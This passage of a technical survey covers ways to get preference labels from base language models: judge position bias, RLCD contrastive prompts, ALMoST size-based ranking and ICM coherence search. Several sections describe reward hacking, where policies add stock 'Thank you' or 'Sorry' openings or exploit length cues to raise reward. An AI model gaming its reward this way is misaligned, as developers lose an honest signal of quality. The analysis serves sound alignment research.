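| PaLM 2 S | 21% | Second, in 91% | 73.8% |
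| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 18% | First, in 94% | 78.0% |

The smallest model's choice therefore depended on the order of the summaries rather than their content for more than half the pairs. The favoured position also changes with model size, so a correction worked out for one model could make another worse, whereas swapping the order works whichever position a model favours.

Position bias may account for most of the 15-point gap in agreement between the smallest and largest models. If the averaged label is no better than a coin flip whenever swapping the responses changes the verdict, the smallest model's overall agreement of 62.7% implies about 79% agreement on the other 44% of pairs. The same calculation gives 80% for the middle model and 84% for the largest. The assumption is rough, since averaging probably recovers some information from the unstable pairs, and the stable pairs are probably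 easier. Still, the estimate suggests dropping any pair where the swap changes the winner. With a judge like PaLM 2 XS, this would shrink 40,000 pairs to about 17,600, but more are easy to generate.

LLaMA-7B may have had the same weakness. Yang and colleagues noticed that it might prefer the second response, and in all five harmlessness examples they published for it, the second response got the higher probability. They don't mention swapping the order of the responses when they describe the judging step. Five examples are too few to prove much, but a swap would have been sensible.

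### Base and instruction-tuned judges compared

Few studies directly compare base and instruction-tuned judges. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Beyond the Surface*, a study of self-preference, which is a judge's tendency to favour its own responses. They gave the base models two worked examples, then read and normalised the probabilities of A and B with the responses presented in both orders, much as in the procedure above.

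Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own response may really be better. Chen and colleagues therefore had three strong commercial and open models judge the same pairs, and subtracted how often those judges chose a model's response from how often the model itself chose it. In one set of pairings, this excess was 25.6 percentage points for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.2 for the instruction-tuned version. The excess was also smaller for the larger model in another pairing, at 21.6 points for the 8B base model and 0.4 for the 70B base model.

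Part of the effect comes from style. When another model rewrote both sets of responses in the same lively style, the 8B base model's excess fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. This fits the idea that a small base model rates text as better partly because the text is familiar.

The reference judgements agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 test cases, but their errors are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points. The result for the 70B model is more useful to a developer choosing a simulator, because it suggests that a large enough base model can be a fairly neutral judge. Self-preference also matters less when both responses come from the policy, as they normally do, but it becomes a serious problem if one comes from the simulator.

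Base models now seem to get less attention as judges. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced these experiments, and the judges it lists are all instruction-tuned. It still showed the judges each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the results.

### When judging is worse than guessing

Some errors are unavoidable when both responses come from the same model and the same prompt, because they are often about equally good. Yang and colleagues describe this with a simple model. The quality of responses varies with a standard deviation of $\sigma_G$, and the judge misreads the quality of each response by a random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma_D$. If both follow normal distributions, the share of correct labels is:

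$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_D}$$

When the judge's errors have the same standard deviation as the responses' true quality, the judge picks the better response 75% of the time. Doubling the standard deviation of the errors reduces accuracy to 65%, and halving it raises accuracy to 85%. Accuracy is much lower when the two responses are close in quality. With both standard deviations at 1, Yang and colleagues' simulation gave 52.8% accuracy on pairs whose true qualities differed by 0.2 or less.

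In this model, even a judge whose labels are pure noise gets half of them right. Position bias also pulls accuracy towards 50% but no lower, as long as the better response is equally likely to come first or second. Yang and colleagues trained reward models on labels from LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B, then measured how often each reward model agreed with human preference labels. Their results for harmlessness were below 50%.

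| Judge | Harmlessness, no examples | Harmlessness, with examples | Helpfulness, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.6% | 40.6% | 60.6% |
| LLaMA-30B | 45.7% | 57.0% | 66.2% |

A reward model that is right 35.6% of the time has learned a real pattern but ranks responses the wrong way round. Reversing its choices would give 64.4% accuracy, but a developer with no human labels would have no way of knowing that. The labels were less far off. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, agreed with 44% of LLaMA-7B's harmlessness labels and 46% of LLaMA-30B's. Training on thousands of pairs tends to average out random mistakes and keep consistent ones, which may be why the 7B reward model ended up further below 50% than its labels.

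Yang and colleagues suggest several explanations, one of which is that small models react to individual words. A model asked which response is "less harmful" may pick the more harmful one because it reacts to "harmful" and overlooks "less". This would produce the consistent reversal that the figures suggest. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* happened to avoid the problem because its harmlessness prompt asked for the *most* harmful response, so the other one could be treated as preferred. None of these studies tested the two wordings against each other on a base model, which would be a useful and inexpensive experiment.

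Another explanation is that the judge and the annotators had different standards. Many of the 16 principles cover friendliness or helpfulness as well as harmlessness. The human labels came from an earlier Anthropic dataset, and Bai and colleagues say that its annotators had probably rewarded evasive answers. A judge that favored warm, engaged responses would then disagree with an annotator who preferred a flat refusal.

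Yang and colleagues also ran a version with principles only about harm, such as choosing the less toxic response. The policy trained on LLaMA-7B's judgements still lost 80.3% of comparisons to RLCD. This suggests that differing standards aren't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out the first explanation, since the new principles still contained words like "harmful" and "toxic".

Mistakes in the human labels may also have contributed, but they can't be the main cause, because the largest PaLM 2 agreed with up to 72.1% of harmlessness labels from the same source.

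The best-supported explanation, though also the least specific, is that judging harm takes both a large model and worked examples. Yang and colleagues point out that Bai and colleagues' earlier results show the same pattern, with accuracy near chance unless the model had well over 10 billion parameters and examples to follow. In their own tests, adding examples from Bai and colleagues raised the 30B model's accuracy by 11 points and the 7B model's by only 5. Of the four combinations of size and prompt, only LLaMA-30B with examples did better than chance. Its accuracy was still only 57.0%, well below its accuracy on helpfulness without examples, and the policy trained on the resulting labels fell back on stock replies.

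## Building pairs in which the better response is known in advance

LLaMA-7B was a poor judge of harm, but it could write a cruel or considerate reply with a suitable prompt. A developer can use that ability to build a constructed pair, whose label comes from how the simulator produced the two responses instead of from a judge. The simulator writes one response under conditions that should make it good and another under conditions that should make it worse, and the first is automatically labeled "better". RLCD creates these conditions by changing a few words in the prompt, while ALMoST, a method from Kim and colleagues, changes the size of the model and the quality of its prompt.

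### Two prompts that differ by a phrase

RLCD builds each pair in five steps:

1. Take a conversation that stops where the assistant is about to reply.
2. Make two copies. In one, add a short phrase such as "(harmless response)" to the label that introduces the assistant's next turn. In the other, add "(harmful response)".
3. In both copies, add the opposite phrase to every earlier assistant turn.
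4. Have the simulator continue each copy.
5. Label the continuation of the "harmless" copy as the better response, without checking either text.

The phrases only steer the simulator. The policy later answers ordinary prompts without them.

Step 3 suits a text predictor. Many of the harmlessness conversations already contain bad replies from the assistant, and a base model tends to continue with similar ones. If the earlier replies carry the phrase "(unhelpful, dishonest, toxic response)" and the next one carries the opposite, the most natural continuation is a change of behaviour. Yang and colleagues say only that the step is meant to increase the contrast between the two responses. Because a base model often keeps generating text after the assistant's reply, they cut each continuation where LLaMA began to write the human's next message. If LLaMA never began one, they sampled again, up to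 five times.

In the conversation about ruining someone's reputation, LLaMA-7B's response to the positive prompt called the plan a bad idea and warned of serious consequences for the victim. Its response to the negative prompt began "By all means, please do". Most people would agree on which response is better. For the same conversation, both of the judged method's responses went along with the plan, yet LLaMA-7B scored one above the other by 0.577 to 0.422, a wider margin than it gave most pairs.

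Many constructed pairs are less clear. When an irritated user demanded an explanation of winter temperatures, LLaMA-7B's positive response said that it was working a night shift and asked whether it could answer tomorrow. When another user wanted to vandalise a mailbox, LLaMA-30B's positive response said there were lots of ways it could help but then declined to be specific. The negative response offered to "help you do evil" but also scolded the user for "unethical, immoral, illegal desires". One of the phrases used to prompt negative responses was "(illegal, unethical, immoral response)", so the simulator had probably copied words from its instruction into the reply.

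### Writing the phrases

Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the phrases. The positive prompt must be more likely than the negative one to produce the quality the developer wants, and the two prompts must otherwise be as similar as possible on the surface. They suggest paying more attention to the second rule, because even small hints influenced RLCD.

For harmlessness they wrote 16 pairs to match the 16 principles in Constitutional AI, and drew one at random for each conversation. Six of them are:

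| Positive phrase | Negative phrase |
|---|---|
| (harmless, helpful response) | (harmful, unhelpful response) |
| (thoughtful response) | (thoughtless response) |
| (law-abiding, ethical response) | (illegal, unethical response) |
| (politically correct response) | (racist, sexist, socially biased response) |
| (inoffensive response) | (offensive response) |
| (simulating a very kind person) | (simulating a really evil person) |

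Most of these pairs follow the second rule closely, but the "politically correct" pair does not. Its negative phrase is longer and refers to racism and sexism, so the negative responses may bring up race and sex more often. A reward model could then learn to penalise the subjects themselves, even in a sensible answer about discrimination.

The helpfulness prompts used only one pair of phrases, "(giving a helpful response)" and "(giving an unhelpful response)". For story outlines, the contrast was in the opening words of the response. One positive opening introduced an outline with "some interesting twists and turns", while its negative counterpart introduced a very generic one. Another negative opening described the premise as difficult and introduced an outline on a slightly different topic. All the openings ended with "1.", so the simulator would start a numbered list either way.

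The phrases are shorter than the judging principles, and Yang and colleagues removed many references to politeness from them. When those references were included, the policy quickly learned to raise its reward by starting most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry".

A small difference between the two sets of responses is enough to cause this. Suppose that 30% of positive responses open with "Thank you" or "Sorry", compared with 10% of negative ones, and that the two responses in a pair are independent. In 27% of pairs only the positive response has such an opening, and in 7% only the negative one does. If the opening were the only thing the reward model could see, the best-fitting score for it would be:

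$$\log\frac{0.27}{0.07} \approx 1.35$$

The policy can gain those 1.35 points on every prompt by using the opening, so the opening can end up in nearly all of its responses, even though it appears in fewer than a third of the simulator's good ones.

### Does the contrast matter?

RLCD's positive phrases might give it an unfair advantage by simply leading to better responses. Yang and colleagues tested this by having LLaMA-7B write both of the judged method's responses from the positive prompt and then judge them. In GPT-4's comparisons, the RLCD policy beat the resulting policy 81.2% of the time on harmlessness and 89.9% on helpfulness, compared with 84.8% and 85.4% against the ordinary judged method. The positive phrases made no consistent difference to the judged method's results.

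Yang and colleagues conclude that the contrast between the prompts is what matters, but the control supports a narrower conclusion because LLaMA-7B was the judge in both versions. If its labels were close to random, better responses could not have helped much. A competent judge might have used them well, but the control tested only the 7B simulator. Contrast was also not enough by itself. When LLaMA-7B judged RLCD's own contrasting pairs, the policy trained on its labels was much worse than the one trained on the constructed labels.

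### When a constructed label beats a judged one

A constructed label is wrong whenever the positive prompt produces the worse response. Yang and colleagues analyse how often this happens with the same simple model they use for judges, where $\sigma_G$ is the spread in the quality of responses to one prompt and $\sigma_D$ is the spread of the judge's errors. For RLCD, they add $d$, the gap between the average quality of responses to the positive prompt and to the negative one.

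The difference in quality between two such responses then varies around $d$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_G\sqrt{2}$. The label is right whenever that difference is above zero, which happens with probability:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma_G\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. With $\sigma_G$ at 1, a gap of zero gives 50% accuracy, a gap of 1 gives 76% and a gap of 3 gives 98%. The formula has no term for judge error because this method doesn't use a judge.

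The gap RLCD needs to break even therefore depends on how good the alternative judge is. The table gives the break-even gap for judges of different quality, with $\sigma_G$ fixed at 1.

| Judge's error, $\sigma_D$ | Accuracy of judged labels | Gap at which constructed labels match it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 1.48 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 2.01 |

Labels set by the prompts can easily be more accurate than those from a small base model with noisy judgement. As the judge improves, the prompts have to produce responses that differ more in quality to match its accuracy, and the examples become less informative. With a gap of 3, only 1.2% of pairs have true qualities within 0.2 of each other, compared with 11% when both responses come from one prompt. The reward model would be trained on very few of the close comparisons that teach fine distinctions.

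The close pairs that remain can still have better labels, which is less obvious. Suppose the true qualities of two responses differ by $x$. Under the same assumptions, the probability that the positive prompt wrote the better one is:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-xd/\sigma_G^2}}$$

When $x$ is 0.1 and the gap is 3, this is 57.4%. Yang and colleagues got the same figure by simulating pairs that differed by at most 0.2. On those pairs, a judge with $\sigma_D = 1$ reached only 52.8%. For very close pairs, construction is more accurate than that judge when the gap exceeds about 1.13.

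This result assumes that quality lies on a single scale and follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both prompts, that the phrases change only the average, and that the judge's errors are random and don't favour either response. The last assumption clearly failed for harmlessness, where the judged labels were worse than chance.

The reward model trained on human preferences agreed with 54% of RLCD's harmlessness labels from LLaMA-7B and 60% of those from LLaMA-30B. For helpfulness, it agreed with 68% and 74%. Under the formula, these figures imply gaps of 0.14, 0.36, 0.66 and 0.91 times the spread in quality. All four are below 0.95, yet the constructed labels were more accurate than the judged ones in every case, so the judges' errors must have been larger than the spread in quality ($\sigma_D > \sigma_G$). For helpfulness, the reward model agreed with 56% of LLaMA-7B's judged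 labels, which implies errors about five times as large as the spread, and 66% of LLaMA-30B's, which implies errors nearly twice as large. These are rough estimates because the reward model also makes mistakes, which probably pull all the figures towards 50%.

Yang and colleagues expect a larger simulator's responses to vary less in quality, so the same phrases would produce a relatively wider gap between paired responses. They suggest using weaker phrases with larger models to keep some difficult pairs in the data. Their 30B experiment used the same phrases as the 7B one, so it did not test this idea.

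### Ranking responses by the model that wrote them

ALMoST compares responses from different models and prompts, using the rule of thumb that larger models, and prompts with more and better example conversations, give better responses. Kim and colleagues used five combinations of base LLaMA model and prompt, and ranked the responses in the order below without reading them. The last column shows the results of a separate check, in which GPT-4 compared each combination's responses with those of Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model trained on InstructGPT's outputs. GPT-4 judged responses to 80 questions and saw each pair in both orders, giving 160 verdicts per combination.

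| Assumed rank | Model | Examples in the prompt | Wins against Alpaca-7B, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLaMA-30B | 3 "Faithful" | 77 |
| 2 | LLaMA-30B | 5 "HHH" | 39 |
| 3 | LLaMA-13B | 3 "HHH" | 17 |
| 4 | LLaMA-7B | 3 "HHH" | 12 |
| 5 | LLaMA-7B | 1 "HHH" | 12 |

The HHH examples are conversations that Anthropic researchers wrote to illustrate a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Kim and colleagues rewrote three of them as the Faithful examples, with longer and more carefully formatted answers. In one HHH conversation, someone asks whether adding salt matters when making spaghetti, and the assistant asks what they mean. The Faithful version answers at once with a numbered list, then gives a full recipe.

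LLaMA-30B generated about 10,000 more questions from 10 handwritten ones, and each of the five combinations answered every question. Five ranked responses can form ten pairs, so there were up to 100,000 comparisons. Two filters then removed the doubtful comparisons.

The first filter discarded responses that contained or began with stock expressions such as "I don't know" or "well". It also checked length, because very short responses were often failures. If $M$ is the average length of the five responses and $S$ their standard deviation, the filter kept a pair only if the supposedly better response was longer than the other response or longer than $M - S/2$. For example, with an average of 400 characters and a standard deviation of 300, the threshold is 250, so a 260-character response could beat a 900-character one but a 100-character response could not. This left some pairs in which the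 shorter response won, so the reward model couldn't rely on length alone.

The second filter was another reward model, trained on about 20,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Kim and colleagues kept a comparison only if this model scored the assumed better response higher. They trained the final reward model on the 13,687 comparisons that remained.

The second filter weakens the claim that the preferences came from base models, because it was trained on Stack Exchange users' votes, which are a form of human preference. On Anthropic's human-labelled helpfulness data, the filter alone scored 63.7%, and the final reward model scored 65.2%. Without this filter, the ALMoST reward model still scored 63.3%, so the ranking rule carried a useful signal.

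### How well the tuned model did

LLaMA-7B first learned to imitate conversations in which LLaMA-30B wrote four replies and the reward model picked the best. It then went through reinforcement learning against the same reward model. The table compares it with other small models on two multiple-choice tests. One has 221 questions about which of two responses is more helpful, honest or harmless. The other, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

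| Model | Learned from | HHH test | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly-v2 7B | Human demonstrations | 52.0% | 24.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | InstructGPT's outputs | 62.9% | 19.5% |
| ALMoST, imitation only | LLaMA base models | 67.8% | 31.5% |
| ALMoST, with reinforcement learning | LLaMA base models | 68.8% | 38.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | Users' conversations with ChatGPT | 74.7% | 52.5% |

Human raters ranked the models in a similar order. They preferred the final ALMoST model to Alpaca in 55.0% of comparisons and to Dolly-v2 in 58.8%. Against Vicuna, it won 25%, tied 25% and lost the rest. This was a strong result in 2023 for a model with no aligned teacher, though the loss to Vicuna also shows how much a good aligned teacher helped.

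Most of the improvement probably came from imitation. Reinforcement learning raised the HHH score by only one point, and people preferred the final model to the imitation-only version in 37.5% of comparisons, with 36.3% tied. However, the reward model had also helped choose the text for imitation. When Kim and colleagues skipped this step and used LLaMA-30B's first reply, the imitation model's win rate against Alpaca fell from 54.3% to 40.0%. Using the HHH examples instead of the Faithful ones reduced it to 15.0%.

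The prompt had a bigger effect than the reward model here, and it also produced an exception to the rule of thumb. LLaMA-7B with the Faithful examples beat Alpaca in 52 of 160 comparisons, while LLaMA-30B with five HHH examples won only 39, so ranking by size alone would have put these two in the wrong order. Kim and colleagues avoided this case by giving the best prompt only to the largest model, but their top rank therefore combines the advantages of size and prompt.

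The rule also fails on individual questions. Asked about the most widely spoken language in South America, LLaMA-30B with HHH examples replied that it didn't know offhand and would search the web, while LLaMA-7B answered "Spanish". The first filter caught that case. But the top-ranked response to the same question added 410 million Spanish speakers to 17.7 million more and got 537 million, which is the wrong sum and more than the continent's population. The rule can't detect such errors because it ranks responses by model and prompt, without checking their content.

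### What else a reward model could learn

The simulator writes both responses in an RLCD pair from almost the same prompt, so its general tendencies mostly affect both equally. The remaining differences come from the phrase that varies between the prompts, and they include tone, copied words and length. The policy trained on LLaMA-7B's helpfulness pairs wrote 118 tokens per response on average, compared with 35 for the judged method and 79 for the untuned model. Longer answers are often more helpful, so some of that increase is legitimate.

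Leaving a quality out of the phrases can also make the policy worse. When Yang and colleagues used phrases about harm but not helpfulness, the policy often gave replies unrelated to the conversation. Such replies are harmless, so the contrast between the phrases did not discourage them.

ALMoST gives a reward model many more shortcuts. The top-ranked responses come from a different model and follow different examples, so anything typical of LLaMA-30B with a Faithful prompt can serve as a sign of quality. Length is the clearest case. Always choosing the longer response is right 59.4% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness data, while the ALMoST reward model scored only 55.5% without the first filter.

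Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, show how serious this can be for safety. They used DPO to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on preference pairs from various sources, then measured how often 100 requests designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded. For Llama 2 7B, 47% succeeded when a larger model's responses counted as better and the policy's own as worse, compared with 10% when the policy wrote all the responses and a reward model chose the best and worst. The source of the pairs made almost no difference to scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests.

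That comparison changes both who wrote the responses and how they were labelled. A fairer one uses the reward model as the labeller throughout. When the reward model chose from a pool of responses by 11 models, the success rate for Llama 2 7B was 25%, still well above 10%. The policy's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models.

Wang and colleagues think the cause is that responses from different models are too easy to tell apart. A simple linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the policy's own with almost no overlap, and the training loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. The policy had apparently learned to recognise which model wrote a response rather than what makes a response safe. They could not identify the cue it relied on. In similar pairs whose better response came from an existing dataset, the success rate was 51%. Matching the lengths lowered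 it only to 49%, while matching relevance raised it to 53% and removing formatting marks raised it to 60%.

These results are more of a warning for ALMoST than for RLCD, though they don't directly test either. The larger models in these experiments were finished assistants, whereas ALMoST's simulators were base models from one family, which presumably write more alike. A developer can run the same check before training with little compute. If a linear classifier can almost perfectly separate the better responses from the worse ones, the reward model may be able to do so without learning anything about quality. Very poor separation is also a bad sign, because the pairs may contain little signal. Wang and colleagues got the safest models from pairs between these extremes.

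### Later ways of constructing pairs

Ranking responses by the size of the model that wrote them has become more common since 2023, mostly with models that have already had post-training. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that labels based on size agreed with GPT-4o's preferences 80.5% of the time for one pair of small instruction-tuned models. Training on these labels gave broadly similar results to training on GPT-4o's labels.

 

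Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, use the same rule but call size a noisy proxy for quality. For search tasks, they removed the larger model's badly formatted responses but kept the smaller model's, deliberately making correct formatting a cue for the better response. This is reasonable when a search tool only works with correctly formatted requests.

Correct labels may matter less than they seem to. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built pairs of solutions to mathematics problems with every combination of right and wrong answers. Training on any of the four versions raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when wrong solutions were labelled better than right ones. The gains are small, but they suggest that the model was learning something other than correctness from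 the pairs. When Lee and colleagues took the better solutions from larger and larger models, the gap in reasoning quality between the paired solutions widened. Scores on science and coding improved, but scores on mathematics, the subject of the training problems, hardly changed.

Other recent methods keep a single model as the author, as RLCD does. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, construct pairs to train a model that writes marking criteria, which a small judge then uses to score the policy. They tried three kinds of contrast:

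- a response from the current policy against one from an earlier stage of its training
- a response written with the marking criteria in view against one written without them
- a response to the real question against a response to a question that the model had guessed from the first response

The policies averaged 69.3%, 68.6% and 68.6% respectively across 12 benchmarks, so the choice of contrast made little difference. Combining all three gave 67.8%. The first kind relies on training always improving the policy, which is risky if the policy has started to exploit its reward.

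*RLCSD* (2026) applies the contrast to individual tokens. It compares how well each token of a solution fits with a correct hint and with a wrong one, and uses the difference as a training signal. With a single wrong hint, the signal pointed the wrong way on 51% of incorrect solutions, because the hint often contained a different kind of mistake from the solution. Averaging over several wrong hints reduced this to under 8%. RLCD may have a similar weakness, since a response can be bad in many ways and each negative phrase covers only one or a few of them. Drawing from 16 phrase pairs adds variety across the dataset, but each conversation still gets only one negative response.

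## Letting a base model find a consistent set of labels

Constructing pairs requires no judge, but it works only when the simulator writes the responses. A developer who wants to label pairs sampled from the policy still needs a judge, and base models often judge badly when given one question at a time. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, labels a whole dataset together. Without using human labels, it searches for the set of labels that fit best with one another according to the base model.

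### How the search works

ICM labels claims as true or false. Each preference pair gives two claims, "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" and the reverse. ICM scores a set of labels $D$ on two properties.

Mutual predictability measures how easily the model can guess each label from all the others. The developer puts every other claim and its label in the prompt, reads off the probability of the remaining label, and repeats this for every claim:

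$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label and $\theta$ is the base model. A total close to zero means that the model can easily predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels express a single concept the model has learned.

$I(D)$ measures logical consistency by counting contradictions among the labels. For example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true, and two solutions to a mathematics problem can't both be correct if they reach different answers. Without the consistency requirement, the search can label every claim "True", which makes the labels very predictable but useless. This happened almost every time on Alpaca, a dataset of paired responses to user requests.

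The overall score is:

$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot P(D) - I(D)$$

Wen and colleagues started with $\alpha$ at 50 and lowered it to 20 or 30 if the search was rejecting too many labels. The number of possible label sets doubles with every claim, so they used an approximate search:

1. Label about eight claims at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, strongly favouring unlabelled ones that are logically linked to labelled ones. The search can also return to a claim it has already labelled.
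3. Give it whichever label the model finds more probable with the other labelled claims in the prompt.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of labels for the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$ by an amount $\Delta$, keep it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.

The last step comes from simulated annealing, a search technique that accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck. As the temperature $T$ falls from 10 to about 1.3 over the first thousand steps, the chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 2 falls from 82% to 21%.

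### Four claims about two pairs

Suppose one user's dog has died and another wants to apologise for missing a wedding. Each gets a considerate response and a mocking one. Claims 1 and 3 are that the considerate response is better, and claims 2 and 4 are that the mocking one is. The probabilities below are invented, and $\alpha$ is 50.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | What they amount to | Probability of each label, given the other three | $I(D)$ | $U(D)$ |
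|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | Considerate responses win | 0.90 | 0 | −21.1 |
| False, True, False, True | Mocking responses win | 0.70 | 0 | −71.3 |
| True, False, False, True | One of each | 0.40 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, True, True, True | Everything is true | 0.90 | 4 | −25.1 |

The mixed labels score worst because no single idea explains them. The labels in the second row consistently prefer mockery, and they score lower only because the model assigns a low probability to calling a mocking response "more helpful and harmless". The search therefore depends on the wording of the claim to get the labels the right way round.

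The search can recover from wrong initial labels. If the first random labels mark the mocking response about the dog as better, the model may still label the considerate response about the wedding as better. When the search returns to claim 1, that second pair is in the prompt and can change the label to "True". The repair step then changes claim 2 to "False". In a test on truthfulness with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, starting with entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately.

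The fourth row has close to the highest score. Its two contradictions lower its score by 4 points because the formula counts each one from both sides. If the probabilities were 0.92 instead of 0.90, the row would score −20.7 and come first. With $\alpha$ at 50, the penalty is small compared with the gains from predictability. That probably explains why Wen and colleagues still found many contradictions when they only maximised the score, and why they added the repair step.

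### How good the labels are

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on labels from three sources and measured the models' accuracy on new examples. For comparison, they trained on labels from GPT-4o, OpenAI's assistant model, which answered each question ten times, with the majority answer used as the label.

| Task | Model | Asked directly (approximate) | Trained on reference labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM's labels |
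|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 8B | 48% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 70B | 60% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 70B | 50% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

The Alpaca row matters most for preference labelling. Its human labels for training came from one person per pair, while the test used the majority view of four people. Training on ICM's labels led to better agreement with that majority than training on the single human labels did. The lead is modest relative to the sampling error, which is about 1.5 points on each score for a test of 933 pairs. But even a tie would be impressive, because the base model does no better than chance when asked directly.

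ICM also beat the official Llama chat models by a wide margin, though Wen, Ankner and colleagues note in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that Meta had probably not trained those models on these tasks. Model size also mattered on TruthfulQA, where ICM with the 8B model fell moderately short of training on correct labels, while ICM with the 70B model came close to matching it.

### What simpler methods achieve

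Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, whose team also included Anthropic researchers, had trouble reproducing this result. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, they ran the official code on Alpaca with the same settings. The labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. A developer without human labels could not tell when to stop.

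They also found problems with two of the original comparisons. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the correct answers to decide which claims had to share a label. If the model correctly labeled one of several wrong answers false, the rule marked the others false too, so the 90.9% is probably too high. The prompts also ended with a stray space, which is unusual before a word in Llama's training text. Given "The capital of France is " with the extra space, the model continued with a distance from Spain. Removing the space slightly improved the results of direct questioning, so part of the gap between ICM and the untrained model came from the prompt.

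Shrivastava and colleagues then tested methods that need less compute. Their best one prompts the model for labels, uses some of them as examples in the next round of prompts, and enforces consistency after each round. For a preference pair, that means marking as true whichever of the two opposite claims the model rates as more likely. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap between showing the model no examples and showing it many correctly labelled ones. Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93%. On Alpaca, one example with a random label came within a point of using correct labels, so the base model's main difficulty there was probably understanding the format.

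The simpler methods are also much faster. At each step, ICM recalculates how predictable all the labels so far are, so the work grows with the square of the dataset's size. For 40,000 examples, that would take at least 800 million runs of the model. With the 70B model, Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four H200 chips to label 256 examples with ICM, but about 40 minutes to label 1,000 with their own method.

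Coherence still matters. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) compared ICM's labels with scrambled ones that were equally accurate but less coherent. When used as examples in a model's prompt, the coherent labels gave about eight points more accuracy on two sets of opinion surveys. Reusing the model's own labels as examples tends to make them more predictable from one another, so this method may get most of the benefit without optimising for coherence. The scrambled labels might do less damage in a large training set, where random mistakes partly cancel out.

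More data did not help these methods much. Going from 2,000 training examples to about 30,000 raised accuracy by roughly 10 points with correct labels, but with the unsupervised methods accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at that size. Their explanation is that a small training run draws out what the model already knows, while a large one teaches it something new, which labels from the same model can't do. A smaller policy has more to learn from a large simulator, so extra data may help more in that case.

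### Why coherent labels can still be wrong

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how labelling everything together changes the answers. Suppose a model expects 30% of people to put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. It expects 35% to choose mustard for burgers and 35% to choose ketchup for fries, but only 17.5% to choose both. The model would pick mustard and ketchup if it answered each question separately, but mayonnaise for both if it answered them together, because that is the most likely combination.

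This helps when the model's expectations are sound. Qiu and colleagues prove an accuracy guarantee for a close relative of ICM, but its strength depends on how well the pretrained model's expectations match the true answers. The proof also assumes that some correct labels are available, and they offer only a conjecture for the case where none are.

ICM failed on the poems that mention the sun because it found a coherent set of labels other than the one Wen and colleagues wanted. They say that the method finds only concepts that are already "salient" to the model.

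A developer whose principles differ from common opinion can include them in the labelling question. Wen and colleagues suggest writing a constitution and using ICM to label which response follows each principle more closely. People would still have to check that the model interprets the principles as intended. This approach seems sensible for a principle that is unusual but easy to understand, such as never recommending a branded product.

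Mahbub and colleagues came closest to testing this, by asking for the preferences of a named group. One task used four types of user, including one who wanted short answers with the facts first. Base Llama 3.1 70B labelled which responses each type would prefer, and the instruction-tuned version of the same model was then given those labels as examples. It predicted new preferences with 78.7% accuracy, compared with 79.2% when given correct labels. So the standard doesn't have to be the majority's, provided the model was trained on enough text about the people who hold it.

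Results were worse for groups that the model had learned less about. On survey questions, ICM did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and it made predictions for Brazil worse. For Nigeria, Mahbub and colleagues added four human answers, choosing the questions where the model's labels were least consistent with its other labels. Accuracy rose by 33 points to 70%, whereas with four randomly chosen answers it reached only 42%. The effect is very large for four labels and comes from a single random seed, so the experiment needs repeating.

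Stating a principle doesn't always work either. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B which political statements were factually correct. The statements were already labelled for both accuracy and political leaning, and nearly every method they tried produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. They used the method of reusing labels, which takes less compute, as a stand-in for ICM and did not run ICM itself.

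The same thing could easily happen with preferences. A developer might ask which response gives safer medical advice and get labels for which one sounds kinder. Those labels would be consistent and often right, because kinder responses tend to be safer too. They would be wrong only when the kinder response was less safe.

Many preference pairs also have no right answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with statements of political values, the methods assigned about as much confidence to their labels for the political statements as to those for the mathematics. A confident label therefore does not necessarily mean that people would agree with it.

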